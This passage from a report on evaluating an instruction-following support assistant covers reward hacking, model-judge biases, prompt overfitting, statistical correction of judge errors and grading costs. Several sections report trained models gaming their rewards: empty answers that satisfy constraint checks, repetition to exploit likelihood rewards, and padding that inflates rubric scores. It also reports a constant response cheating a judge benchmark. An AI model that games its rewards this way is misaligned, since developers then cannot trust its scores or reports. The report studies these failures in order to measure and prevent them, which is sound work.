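The checking code stands in for the first factor on the right. The second factor, which the ordinary reward leaves out, is the probability of the answer given the request alone. "Config" scores well on the first factor and very badly on the second.

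CALIF estimates the second factor with a frozen copy of the original model, which calculates the average log-likelihood of the answer's tokens. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them. The log-likelihoods of these two answers, both scored as responses to the request alone, become a lower and an upper bound. The reward then depends on where a new answer falls:

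| Log-likelihood of the new answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below the lower bound | Share of constraints met |
| Between the bounds | Share of constraints met, plus 0.1 if it met any |
| Above the upper bound | 0 |

Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −0.9, and three answers each meet their only constraint. An answer at −5 gets 1, an answer at −1.2 gets 1.1, and an answer at −0.3 gets nothing. The small bonus matters because the training method compares eight answers to the same prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. (If the lower bound happens to exceed the upper one, CALIF gives no bonus and still gives zero above the upper bound.)

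The upper bound is there because likelihood can be hacked too. When the researchers simply added a reward for likelihood, the smallest model began to repeat itself at length, since repetition is easy to predict. These are its results on IFBench:

| Reward used in training | Pass rate | Quality (of 10) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
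| Code plus unlimited likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Across the five set-ups, CALIF reached an average pass rate of 34.64% and a quality of 4.59. It kept about two-fifths of the gain in compliance from training on code alone, with no loss of quality. Penalising the smallest model more heavily for drifting from its original behaviour was a simpler remedy, but it preserved quality only by removing nearly all the improvement, leaving a pass rate of 23.00%.

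Model judges, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the quality scores. Some judges favour longer answers, and training on code alone made the smallest model's answers much shorter, so the measured fall in quality may partly reflect a preference for length. That preference can't explain the whole fall, given answers like "config". CALIF's gain of 0.08 points over the original models is too small to count as an improvement.

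The results followed the same pattern on three benchmarks with broader criteria, including AdvancedIF and FollowBench. CALIF raised 40 of 45 scores above the original models' level, while training on code alone raised 14.

A developer could instead include a model judge's quality score in the reward. Yoon and colleagues tried this on two of the set-ups. Models trained with the stronger of two judges scored higher on quality than those trained with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23, and 5.32 against 4.95), but they met slightly fewer constraints. The comparison favours the judge, because the reward and the final evaluation used the same quality prompt. It also does not show what happens when a model learns the judge's weaknesses.

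### Judges that reward length

AlpacaEval shows how a known bias can become more serious once people compete on a score. Its developers at first did not correct for its bias towards longer answers, because people in their data also preferred them. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, Dubois and colleagues write, models proved able to exploit such biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

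In one test, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its ordinary answers fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction is a regression that estimates how much of the judge's preference comes from length:

P(tested model preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

length term = φ × tanh((length of tested answer − length of baseline answer) / s)

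The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. The model term is the difference in general quality between the two models, and the instruction term accounts for some prompts being harder than others. In the length term, s is the standard deviation of the length differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the judge's choice for this pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so extra words matter less once one answer is much longer.

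After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over the 805 prompts. If two models are equally good and the length term is 0.59 on some prompt, the regression predicts a 64% chance that the judge prefers the longer answer. Setting the length term to zero lowers that prediction to 50%.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Most of the remaining spread was a penalty for concise answers. Part of that penalty may be deserved, since a short answer can leave out something useful, but the regression doesn't show how large that part is.

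The correction can also be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where the full answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers had an uncorrected win rate of 3.7%. An early version of the correction treated the losses as an effect of length and raised the rate to 25.9%. Limiting the size of φ brought it down to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

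*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a constant response unrelated to the prompts achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%.

Evidence on whether newer judges favour longer answers is mixed. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. This fell to 57% when the researchers held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. But *Reliability without Validity* found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one set of conversations, and warns against generalising from that result.

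A preference for longer answers can be justified, because they may be more complete. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested judges on padded and truncated answers to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. Three of the five judges preferred padded answers, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. All five could recognise when a longer answer was more complete.

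The shop shouldn't rely on a length correction, because it estimates which answer would win if both were equally long, whereas the shop has a fixed limit of 120 words.

### Training on expert rubrics

A rubric can cover content as well as format, so it should be harder to satisfy with an empty answer. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, published by Surge AI in June 2026, tested rubrics as a training reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. GPT-5-mini judged each answer against its prompt's criteria, and the reward was the share of criteria met.

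| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen prompts from the same collection (criteria met) | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF (prompts with every criterion met) | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| AdvancedIF, system prompts only | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations (tasks passed) | 41.1% | 51.2% |

The gains extended well beyond the training prompts, which were all single messages. The model improved more on AdvancedIF's system prompts than on its single messages, and memorising prompts or criteria couldn't explain this.

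It is less clear whether the answers improved in ways that no criterion covers. The researchers compared a sample of answers from before and after training and saw no systematic decline, but they didn't measure quality without a rubric. A style that appeals to model judges could raise all four scores. The results also come from a single training run.

The paper describes AdvancedIF as independently designed, with different rubric authors. But Surge also worked with He and colleagues on that benchmark, so shared habits of rubric writing may account for some of the transfer. MultiChallenge is a better test of transfer because a different team built it.

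Other researchers have found serious reward hacking with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions and used three stronger judges to check the criteria that the training judge credited. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger judges rejected grew from 39% to 65%. With a better training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

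Even with the better judge, the medical answers got worse overall. The three strong judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics caused the problem. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain, which rewards adding material and does little to discourage errors or padding. Most of the shop's rules, by contrast, forbid or limit something, and an empty JSON reply meets four of the five. Training on those rules alone would probably produce replies with too little information.

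The amount of training may explain why the two studies reached such different results. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) graded a model's medical answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's climbed to 72%.

A constant difference in leniency could explain a gap between two judges' scores, but not one score falling while the other rises. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) calls this pattern the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which selecting for a higher score makes the real outcome worse. Surge AI's training on 900 prompts may have ended before reaching that point.

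Yang and colleagues reduced the damage by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that meeting any one criterion didn't guarantee a reward. This raised the scores the stronger judge gave the largest model late in training by one to two points on medical questions and six to seven on science.

### Tuning a prompt against a fixed test set

Developers who reword a system prompt until more test messages pass are selecting for high scores, even if they never train a model. Automatic prompt optimisers do this faster, and experiments with them show how much of the improvement carries over to new prompts.

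*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) used a model to rewrite the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. The optimiser chose the candidate that scored highest of seven on 24 tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.202 higher than the original on those tasks, but only 0.079 higher on 500 tasks about other topics.

Lumer and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to picking the winning prompt on a small sample with a noisy judge. Nearly half of that prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but they do not consider this the main cause because the prompt gained only 0.090 on those questions. The selection effect is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and it would affect a person choosing among hand-written prompts just as much.

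A small test set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts for checking whether a claim was supported each got 16 of 24 development examples right. On 120 new examples, they differed by more than eight percentage points.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a smaller loss. The researchers optimised prompts for five benchmarks, including IFBench. Over 17 runs, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the examples used to choose the prompt and 5.2 points on unseen ones. In three of the 12 runs where accuracy rose on the examples used to choose the prompt, it fell on the unseen ones. When the researchers deliberately gave the optimiser the test examples, accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

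An overall gain can also hide new failures. On 42 unseen IFBench prompts, the optimised prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed six answers and broke four. A shop that looked only at the net gain of two would miss that four kinds of message might now get a worse reply.

### Held-out prompts

Held-out prompts are test prompts that play no part in writing, tuning or choosing the version under test. The shop could collect 400 customer messages, use 200 for development and set the other 200 aside. Staff can run the development messages as often as they like and read every failure. Once they settle on a new system prompt, they run it and the current one on the held-out messages. They need both scores from the same set because one set may be harder than the other.

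If the new prompt gains ten points on the development messages and two on the held-out ones, the two-point gain is the better estimate of what customers will see, though with 200 messages it is still rough.

The shop should keep all the messages about one order, along with any variations it has written on them, in the same set. Lumer and colleagues assigned whole topics to one set or another so that an answer learned from one question couldn't help with a similar one. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of medical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) divided their data by consultation and fixed the held-out set before optimisation began.

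Held-out messages become less useful as people use them. If staff read the failures and reword the prompt to fix them, those messages have become development messages. If staff run ten finalists on the held-out set and keep the best, luck again affects the result, which the set was meant to prevent. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends adding new examples periodically, and lists poor results on paraphrased test cases as a symptom of overfitting. A shop with a steady supply of customer messages can replace its held-out set fairly easily.

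Testing on new messages can't reveal a flaw in the grader, however. The assistant that learned to promise refunds vaguely would do so on held-out messages too, and the search for dates would pass every reply. To find the flaw, the shop needs a different grader, such as a staff member who reads some of the replies that passed. Lumer and colleagues ran a small check of this kind, rescoring 12 held-out tasks with a judge from another company, and the improvement remained.

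## Correcting a cheap measure with a small set of human labels

If staff label a random sample of replies, the shop can compare their labels with the judge's verdicts to estimate how much the judge's errors have shifted the pass rate, and then correct for it.

Suppose a judge passes 95% of compliant replies and catches 60% of violations. If 80% of replies comply, the judge passes 95% of those (76% of all replies) and 40% of the violations (another 8%), for a measured pass rate of 84%. If true compliance rises to 90%, the measured rate rises to 89.5%, so a 10-point gain appears as 5.5 points.

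This judge overstates compliance when fewer than about 89% of replies comply and understates it when more do. An assistant that always complied would score only 95%.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

As a formula, the calculation above is:

observed rate = true rate × share of compliant answers passed + (1 − true rate) × (1 − share of violations caught)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

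true rate = (observed rate + share of violations caught − 1) / (share of compliant answers passed + share of violations caught − 1)

An observed rate of 84% becomes (0.84 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.44 / 0.55, or 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

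The shop can also use the first formula to set a release threshold, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If it wants at most 10% of replies to break its rules, the share of replies this judge marks as failing should be below 10.5%, with some margin for chance.

In practice, the shop has to estimate the two error rates. Suppose staff label 200 random replies and find that 160 comply. The judge passed 152 of those 160 and caught 24 of the 40 violations, which gives the same rates as before, 95% and 60%. But the second rate is based on only 40 replies and could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

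That uncertainty carries over into the corrected score. If s is the share of compliant answers passed and c is the share of violations caught, the variance is approximately:

variance = [observed × (1 − observed) / N + true² × s × (1 − s) / k + (1 − true)² × c × (1 − c) / v] / (s + c − 1)²

Here N is the number of answers that only the judge graded, k is the number that people labelled compliant, and v is the number that people labelled as violations. If the judge grades 2,000 other answers and passes 84%, the corrected estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7.9 points. Unlimited judge verdicts would narrow the margin only to 7.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

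The 200 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 80%, plus or minus 5.5 points, since 160 of the 200 randomly chosen replies complied. The correction does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate compliance directly.

A better judge can reverse this. By Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula, when 80% of answers comply, a judge that is equally accurate on compliant answers and violations must be right about 89% of the time to beat human labels alone. When 95% comply, it must be right about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena's human preferences was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval.

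### When the error rates change

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of compliant answers changes, so the shop could in principle measure the judge's error rates once and reuse them for later versions. This works only if the judge grades the new version's replies as accurately as the old version's.

If a new prompt leads to vaguer refund promises, the judge might catch only 40% of violations instead of 60%, while true compliance stays at 80%. The judge would then report 88% compliance, and correcting that score with the old error rates would give 87%. The raw score would show a false gain of four points, and the corrected score a false gain of seven.

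Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case on multiple-choice biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. The judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but was too wide to show which model was better, running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

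A shared correction can mislead even when the judge's error rates don't differ significantly between versions. On maths questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well the judge graded the two models, which were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Wen and colleagues also found that judges tend to do worse as answers improve, so a successful change to the assistant may itself make the old error rates wrong.

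### Prediction-powered inference

A second method makes better use of the labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it to combine a small set of reliable data with many machine-learning predictions, without assuming that the predictions are accurate. For a pass rate, it averages the judge's verdicts over many answers and then adds the average human-minus-judge difference on a small random sample:

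estimate = average judge verdict on N answers + average of (human verdict − judge verdict) on n labelled answers

A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. In the shop's sample of 200, the difference is +1 for the eight compliant replies that the judge failed, −1 for the 16 violations that it passed, and 0 for the rest. The average is (8 − 16) / 200 = −0.04, so the estimate is 84% minus four points, or 80%. The variance is:

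variance = variance of judge verdicts / N + variance of the differences / n

The variance is 0.1344 / 2,000 + 0.1184 / 200 = 0.00066. Its square root, the standard error, is 2.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 5.0 points.

That is slightly better than using the human labels alone, because the differences vary less than the labels do (a variance of 0.118 against 0.16). But adding the judge's verdicts can also make the estimate less precise. If 95% of replies complied, the same judge would agree with staff on 93% of them, yet the differences would have a variance of 0.067 and the labels only 0.048.

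A tuned version avoids this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = average human verdict on n answers + λ × (average judge verdict on N answers − average judge verdict on the n labelled answers)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The best weight for the shop's data is about 0.6. With 200 labels and 2,000 other judged replies, the methods compare as follows:

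| Method | Estimate (true rate 80%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone | 84% | ± 1.6 points |
| Correction for error rates | 80% | ± 7.9 points |
| Human labels alone | 80% | ± 5.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 80% | ± 5.0 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 80% | ± 4.5 points |

The narrowest interval is the only one that excludes the true rate.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the error-rate correction, and that its tuned version is the most precise of the three. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, using human votes on 10% of the comparisons (41 to 49 votes). The error-rate correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 points wide, which are nearly useless, while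 the tuned version gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. A standard calculation gives intervals of about 23 to 26 points from that many votes alone, so using these judges, which often disagreed with the voters, did not make the estimates more precise.

Prediction-powered inference needs labelled answers from the version under test. The shop can't reuse last month's human-minus-judge difference for a new prompt, for the same reason it can't safely reuse old error rates. Both methods also treat the human labels as correct, so if staff overlook vague promises, the corrected score won't reflect them either.

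When publishing a judge-based pass rate, Fiedler recommends stating whether the score is raw or corrected, how many human labels support it, whether the labelled answers came from the model being scored, and which sources of random error the interval covers. A report should also give both of the judge's error rates, with intervals. When two versions answer the same messages, the calculation should keep each pair of answers together.

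### How many labels a judge can save

In the shop's example, the tuned method makes 200 labels about as informative as 300. More judge verdicts would add little. Even with an unlimited number, the labels' value grows by at most this factor:

maximum gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. For the shop's judge, ρ² is 0.36, so the maximum gain is 1.56. Combining 200 labels with the judge's verdicts can therefore give an estimate at most as precise as one from 312 labels alone.

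Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can beat this if verdicts are pass or fail, people label a random sample, and the method doesn't use the content of the answers to predict the judge's mistakes. They also proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers pass. In that case, using the judge helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels.

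Under the second condition, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the assistant does, so it is no more accurate than a grader that passes everything. As an assistant improves, the limit applies to more judges. When 80% of replies comply, the shop's judge is right 88% of the time, so the limit doesn't apply, though the judge still saves little. When 95% comply, the judge is right 93% of the time, so the limit applies and the maximum gain is only 1.25.

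A judge can save more human labels when it makes far fewer mistakes than the assistant. If it makes a tenth as many, Dorner and colleagues' limit on the gain rises from 2 to 20, although the actual gain may be much smaller. Suppose 80% of replies comply, and a better judge passes 98% of compliant replies and catches 90% of violations. This judge gets 3.6% of replies wrong, while the assistant breaks a rule in 20%. The maximum gain is about 4.7, so 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts could give as precise an estimate as more than 900 human labels alone.

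This is most likely when checking an answer is much easier than writing one, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. It may be true of some of the shop's rules, since spotting a refund date is probably easier than satisfying an impatient customer without giving one. Using a strong model to judge a weak one can also greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with pass-or-fail verdicts on general-knowledge questions and chatbot conversations, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

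Using the judge's probability that an answer is right, instead of a plain pass or fail, raised the gain somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the gain slightly exceeded two for a model about five points less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### Choosing which answers people label

These limits assume that people label a random sample. A developer might instead send staff the cases on which judges disagree, because reading replies that every judge passes seems wasteful. This can work, but the developer can't simply average the resulting labels.

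Suppose two judges grade 1,000 replies. They disagree on 100 and both pass the other 900. Staff label every disagreement and a random 100 of the rest:

| Judges' verdicts | Replies | Labelled | Violations found | Replies each label represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 100 | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Both pass | 900 | 100 | 4 | 9 |

Among the 200 labelled replies, 156 comply, a pass rate of 78%. That is far too low for the full set of 1,000 replies, because half of the labels come from the hardest tenth. Those 100 labels include 40 violations. The other 100 labels include 4 violations, and each of these labels represents nine replies, so the estimated total is 40 + 4 × 9 = 76 violations, a pass rate of 92.4%.

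If staff had labelled only the replies on which the judges disagreed, and the shop had trusted the judges on the rest, it would have reported 96%. Weighting the labels could not correct for violations that both judges missed, because staff would never have seen those replies.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this weighting with prediction-powered inference. Their estimate is the average, over all the answers, of:

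judge verdict + (human verdict − judge verdict) / chance of labelling that answer

The second term is zero for an answer that nobody labels. If every answer has the same chance of being labeled, this is essentially ordinary prediction-powered inference. The estimate is more precise when people are more likely to label the answers that the judge gets wrong.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the best design, the chance that people label an answer is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error, up to a maximum of 1. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the expected squared error is the chance that the judge is wrong. If the judge is ten times as likely to be wrong about one answer as another, people should be only about three times as likely to label the first.

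In the example above, labelling every disagreement gives an interval of about plus or minus 3.3 points, no better than labelling 200 replies chosen at random. The best split is about 44 disagreements and 156 replies that both judges passed, which narrows the interval to plus or minus 2.7 points. Most of the labels should go to replies on which the judges agree, because there are so many more of them.

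Targeted labelling can also make the estimate worse. If a reply had a one-in-50 chance of reaching a person and is selected, its label counts as 50 replies, so a confident mistake by the judge can distort the whole estimate. Poor uncertainty scores can therefore lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals (*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, 2025). *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) addresses this by learning a smoother rule for choosing cases. A simpler precaution is to choose some cases at random, as *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) does by mixing 10% random sampling into its targeted selection. The shop could also start with a random batch to learn where the judge tends to fail.

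The shop can weight replies only if it knows each one's chance of selection, which it doesn't for replies that reach staff because a customer complained. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated a similar problem with conversations that users had rated. They selected rejected answers about twice as often as others, then averaged the ratings as if the sample were random. The bias didn't shrink as they added ratings, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time.

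Ordinary prediction-powered inference wouldn't have fixed this, because the human-minus-judge differences would have come from the same skewed sample. Complaints are still useful for finding violations and repairing the prompt, but to estimate how often violations occur, the shop needs a separate sample in which every reply had a known chance of selection.

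## What each method costs over repeated development

Correcting for a judge's errors can save the shop some human labels. The shop saves far more by choosing which judgments people make at all, because it tests the assistant again after every change. A simple formula gives the cost of each method:

total cost = set-up + (versions × prompts × repeats × criteria × price per judgment) + upkeep

If the shop tests 200 versions on 300 prompts, runs each prompt once and checks five rules, it needs 300,000 judgments.

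### A year of testing the support assistant

Published prices cover only raters and model calls. The hours and token counts below are guesses, which a team would need to replace with its own figures.

- **Pace:** the shop tests four versions a week for 50 weeks, and its staff cost $60 an hour.
- **Raters:** one rater spends two and a half minutes on each reply, or 30 seconds per rule. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends paying online raters at least $12 an hour, and Prolific usually charges companies a further 42.8%. That makes $17.14 an hour, or about 14 cents per judgment. Staff spend 20 hours on guidelines and screening, then an hour a week answering raters' questions.
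- **Model judges:** each call checks one rule, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200. A judge prompt takes eight hours to write and validate, plus 20 hours of upkeep over the year. The eight hours include labelling 200 replies at a minute each, since *AI Evals* recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each kind of failure.
- **Code:** a check for the JSON or length rule takes five hours to write and five to maintain. Running it costs almost nothing.

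Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* page lists prices of $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6 Luna. At the high end, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 and $40, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. At these prices, a judgment costs 0.03 cents with the cheaper models and 2.4 cents with the expensive ones.

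| Method | Set-up | Judgments | Upkeep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters for all five rules | $1,200 | $42,840 | $3,000 | $47,040 |
| Expensive judge for all five | $2,400 | $7,200 | $6,000 | $15,600 |
| Cheap judge for all five | $2,400 | $90 | $6,000 | $8,490 |
| Code for two rules, cheap judge for three | $2,040 | $54 | $4,200 | $6,294 |

Judgments make up 91% of the cost with human raters but about 1% with a cheap model judge, where nearly all the money goes on staff time. A team using a cheap judge would therefore save more by maintaining fewer judge prompts than by getting a lower token price.

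The table leaves out public benchmarks because they come with their own prompts and usually need to be run only once per model. Running one on all 200 versions would make little sense because its prompts don't contain the shop's rules.

The raters' total is probably too low. It allows for only one rater per reply, so agreement between raters couldn't be measured. If crowdworkers didn't know the refund policy well enough and the shop's own staff did the rating instead, the same 2,500 hours would cost $150,000.

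The expensive judge's total cost depends heavily on how much it writes. If it produced 2,000 extra tokens of reasoning per judgment, and the provider billed them as output, the calls would cost $31,200 instead of $7,200. That is almost three-quarters of what the raters would be paid. A cheap judge that produced the same amount of reasoning would cost only $390 in total.

### Where the totals cross

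For a short project, raters are cheaper because they need less set-up. On these assumptions, the cheap judge costs less than raters from the seventh version and the expensive judge from the eighth, which comes by the end of the second week.

With a smaller test set, it takes many more versions for a judge to become cheaper than raters. With 50 prompts per version instead of 300, raters stay cheaper than a cheap judge for almost 60 versions. With 20 prompts, they stay cheaper however many versions the shop tests, because maintaining the judge costs more each week than paying people to read 80 replies. A team with a small test set may therefore have no financial reason to build a judge.

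Whether code or a model judge costs less also depends on how much staff time the code takes. A cheap judge for one rule costs about $1,700 over the year, the same as 28 hours of staff time. The JSON and length checks need far less than that. But if staff kept patching the refund check to catch new wordings and spent more than 28 hours on it over the year, a judge would have cost less and could probably have recognised more of the paraphrases.

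Using the expensive judge for the three rules that code can't check adds about $4,270 a year. The shop can decide whether that is worth the money by measuring how many more violations the expensive judge catches in replies the shop has already labelled.

### How far prices have fallen

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared the cost of an experiment in training a model on human preferences with and without language models imitating the raters. Human feedback cost $3,150 and took days, while the simulated version cost $70 and took hours.

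Most of the $3,150 paid for training data. The evaluation alone cost $242 per model, for 805 comparisons by crowdworkers earning a median of $21 an hour. Evaluating 200 versions that way would have cost $48,400, close to the raters' total above, but would have produced only one preference per prompt and no verdicts on separate rules.

The developers of *AlpacaEval* later published prices and speeds for several graders, along with how often each agreed with the majority preference of human raters:

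| Grader | Price per 1,000 comparisons | Time per 1,000 | Agreement with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $300 | 10.2 hours | 65.7% |
| GPT-4 | $13.60 | 24 minutes | 69.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | $0.40 | 3.5 minutes | 67.5% |

Llama cost 1/34 as much as GPT-4 and agreed with people almost as often. But these comparisons tested judges on general preference, on which people often disagree. When judges check single constraints, the gap between weak and strong judges can be much wider, as in IF-RewardBench's results on violations.

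In 2024, evaluating one model with a judge-based benchmark cost $10 on AlpacaEval 2.0 or MT-bench and $25 on Arena-Hard, according to LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. Arena-Hard cost more partly because the judge model compared each of its 500 pairs of answers in both orders.

Judges have since become much cheaper. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* still listed GPT-4 Turbo, the model that judged Arena-Hard, at $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a hundredth as much for input and a sixtieth as much for output. If Haiku used the same number of tokens, the $25 run would now cost 25 to 42 cents.

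Prices can also change mid-project. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% three weeks after launching it. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on August 31, listed the older Haiku 4.5 at ten times the price of Haiku 5.5 by late November.

### Costs that are easy to miss

A team will want to switch judges when one becomes available at a tenth of the price, or a better one at the same price, but scores from the old and new judges won't be comparable. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as Arena-Hard's judge, the score for the same answers from Yi-34B, an open model, rose from 23.1 to 46.6, while the score for a 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers also hadn't changed, fell from 37.9 to 30.6, reversing the two models' order.

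The shop would therefore have to re-score old versions before comparing them with new ones. Halfway through the year, re-scoring 100 versions on three rules would take 90,000 judgments, which would cost $27 with a cheap judge and $2,160 with an expensive one. The shop could re-score only the versions it still needed for comparison. It could also validate the new judge on the 600 replies that staff had labelled for the old one. If the shop had saved only the scores, it would have to generate the replies again, which may be impossible once a provider has retired the model that wrote them.

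*AI Evals* warns that scores may also stop being comparable as a team adds and removes test examples. The simplest remedy is to run the current version on both the old and new test sets.

The shop has to pay to generate the replies whichever grader it uses. Suppose the assistant runs on GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and each reply needs 4,000 tokens of input and 250 of output. Generating the 60,000 replies would then cost $630, seven times as much as having a cheap model judge check them against all five rules.

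Rubrics also take time to maintain, because each new decision about what a rule means requires changes to the guidelines, prompts and labels. The estimate of 20 hours a year per judge prompt could easily be too low for a rule as vague as the apology rule and too high for one that nobody disputes.

The cost of delay is harder to estimate. Model judges take minutes to rate one version's 300 replies, while human raters need a total of 12.5 hours of work. Ten raters could finish in an afternoon if they were all available, but a developer who has to wait a day for each result will probably try fewer ideas.

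Developers can also pay less by waiting longer for results. OpenAI takes 40% off GPT-6.2 Astra's price for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours. On the shop's 1,500 judgments per version, that saves $14.40, the cost of about 14 minutes of staff time. The discount is worthwhile for tests that run overnight, but not when a developer is waiting for the results. With a cheap judge, the saving would be less than 20 cents.

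### The price of precision

Suppose the shop's prompt-level pass rate is 90% and a new version raises it to 92%. Detecting that rise takes more prompts than most teams would expect. If each version answers its own random sample of customer messages, the number needed per version is approximately:

prompts = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 7.85 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 90% and 92%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0736) / 0.0004, or about 3,200 prompts per version. With 300 prompts, the shop could reliably detect only a rise to about 96% or a fall to about 82%.

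Giving both versions the same messages reduces the number. When the samples differ, one version may score better just because it happened to get easier customers. When the messages are the same, that luck cancels out, and only the messages on which the verdicts differ tell the shop anything about which version is better:

prompts = 7.85 × [fixed + broken − (fixed − broken)²] / (fixed − broken)²

"Fixed" is the share of messages that only the new version passes, and "broken" is the share that only the old one passes. If the new version fixes 4% and breaks 2%, the shop needs about 1,200 messages. If it fixes 3% and breaks 1%, the shop needs about 800. If the two versions' failures were unrelated, the new version would fix 9.2% and break 7.2%, and the shop would again need 3,200.

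The next table shows the cost of comparing two versions on all five rules:

| Comparison | Judgments | Raters | Expensive judge | Cheap judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 shared prompts | 3,000 | $428 | $72 | $0.90 |
| 1,200 shared prompts | 12,000 | $1,714 | $288 | $3.60 |
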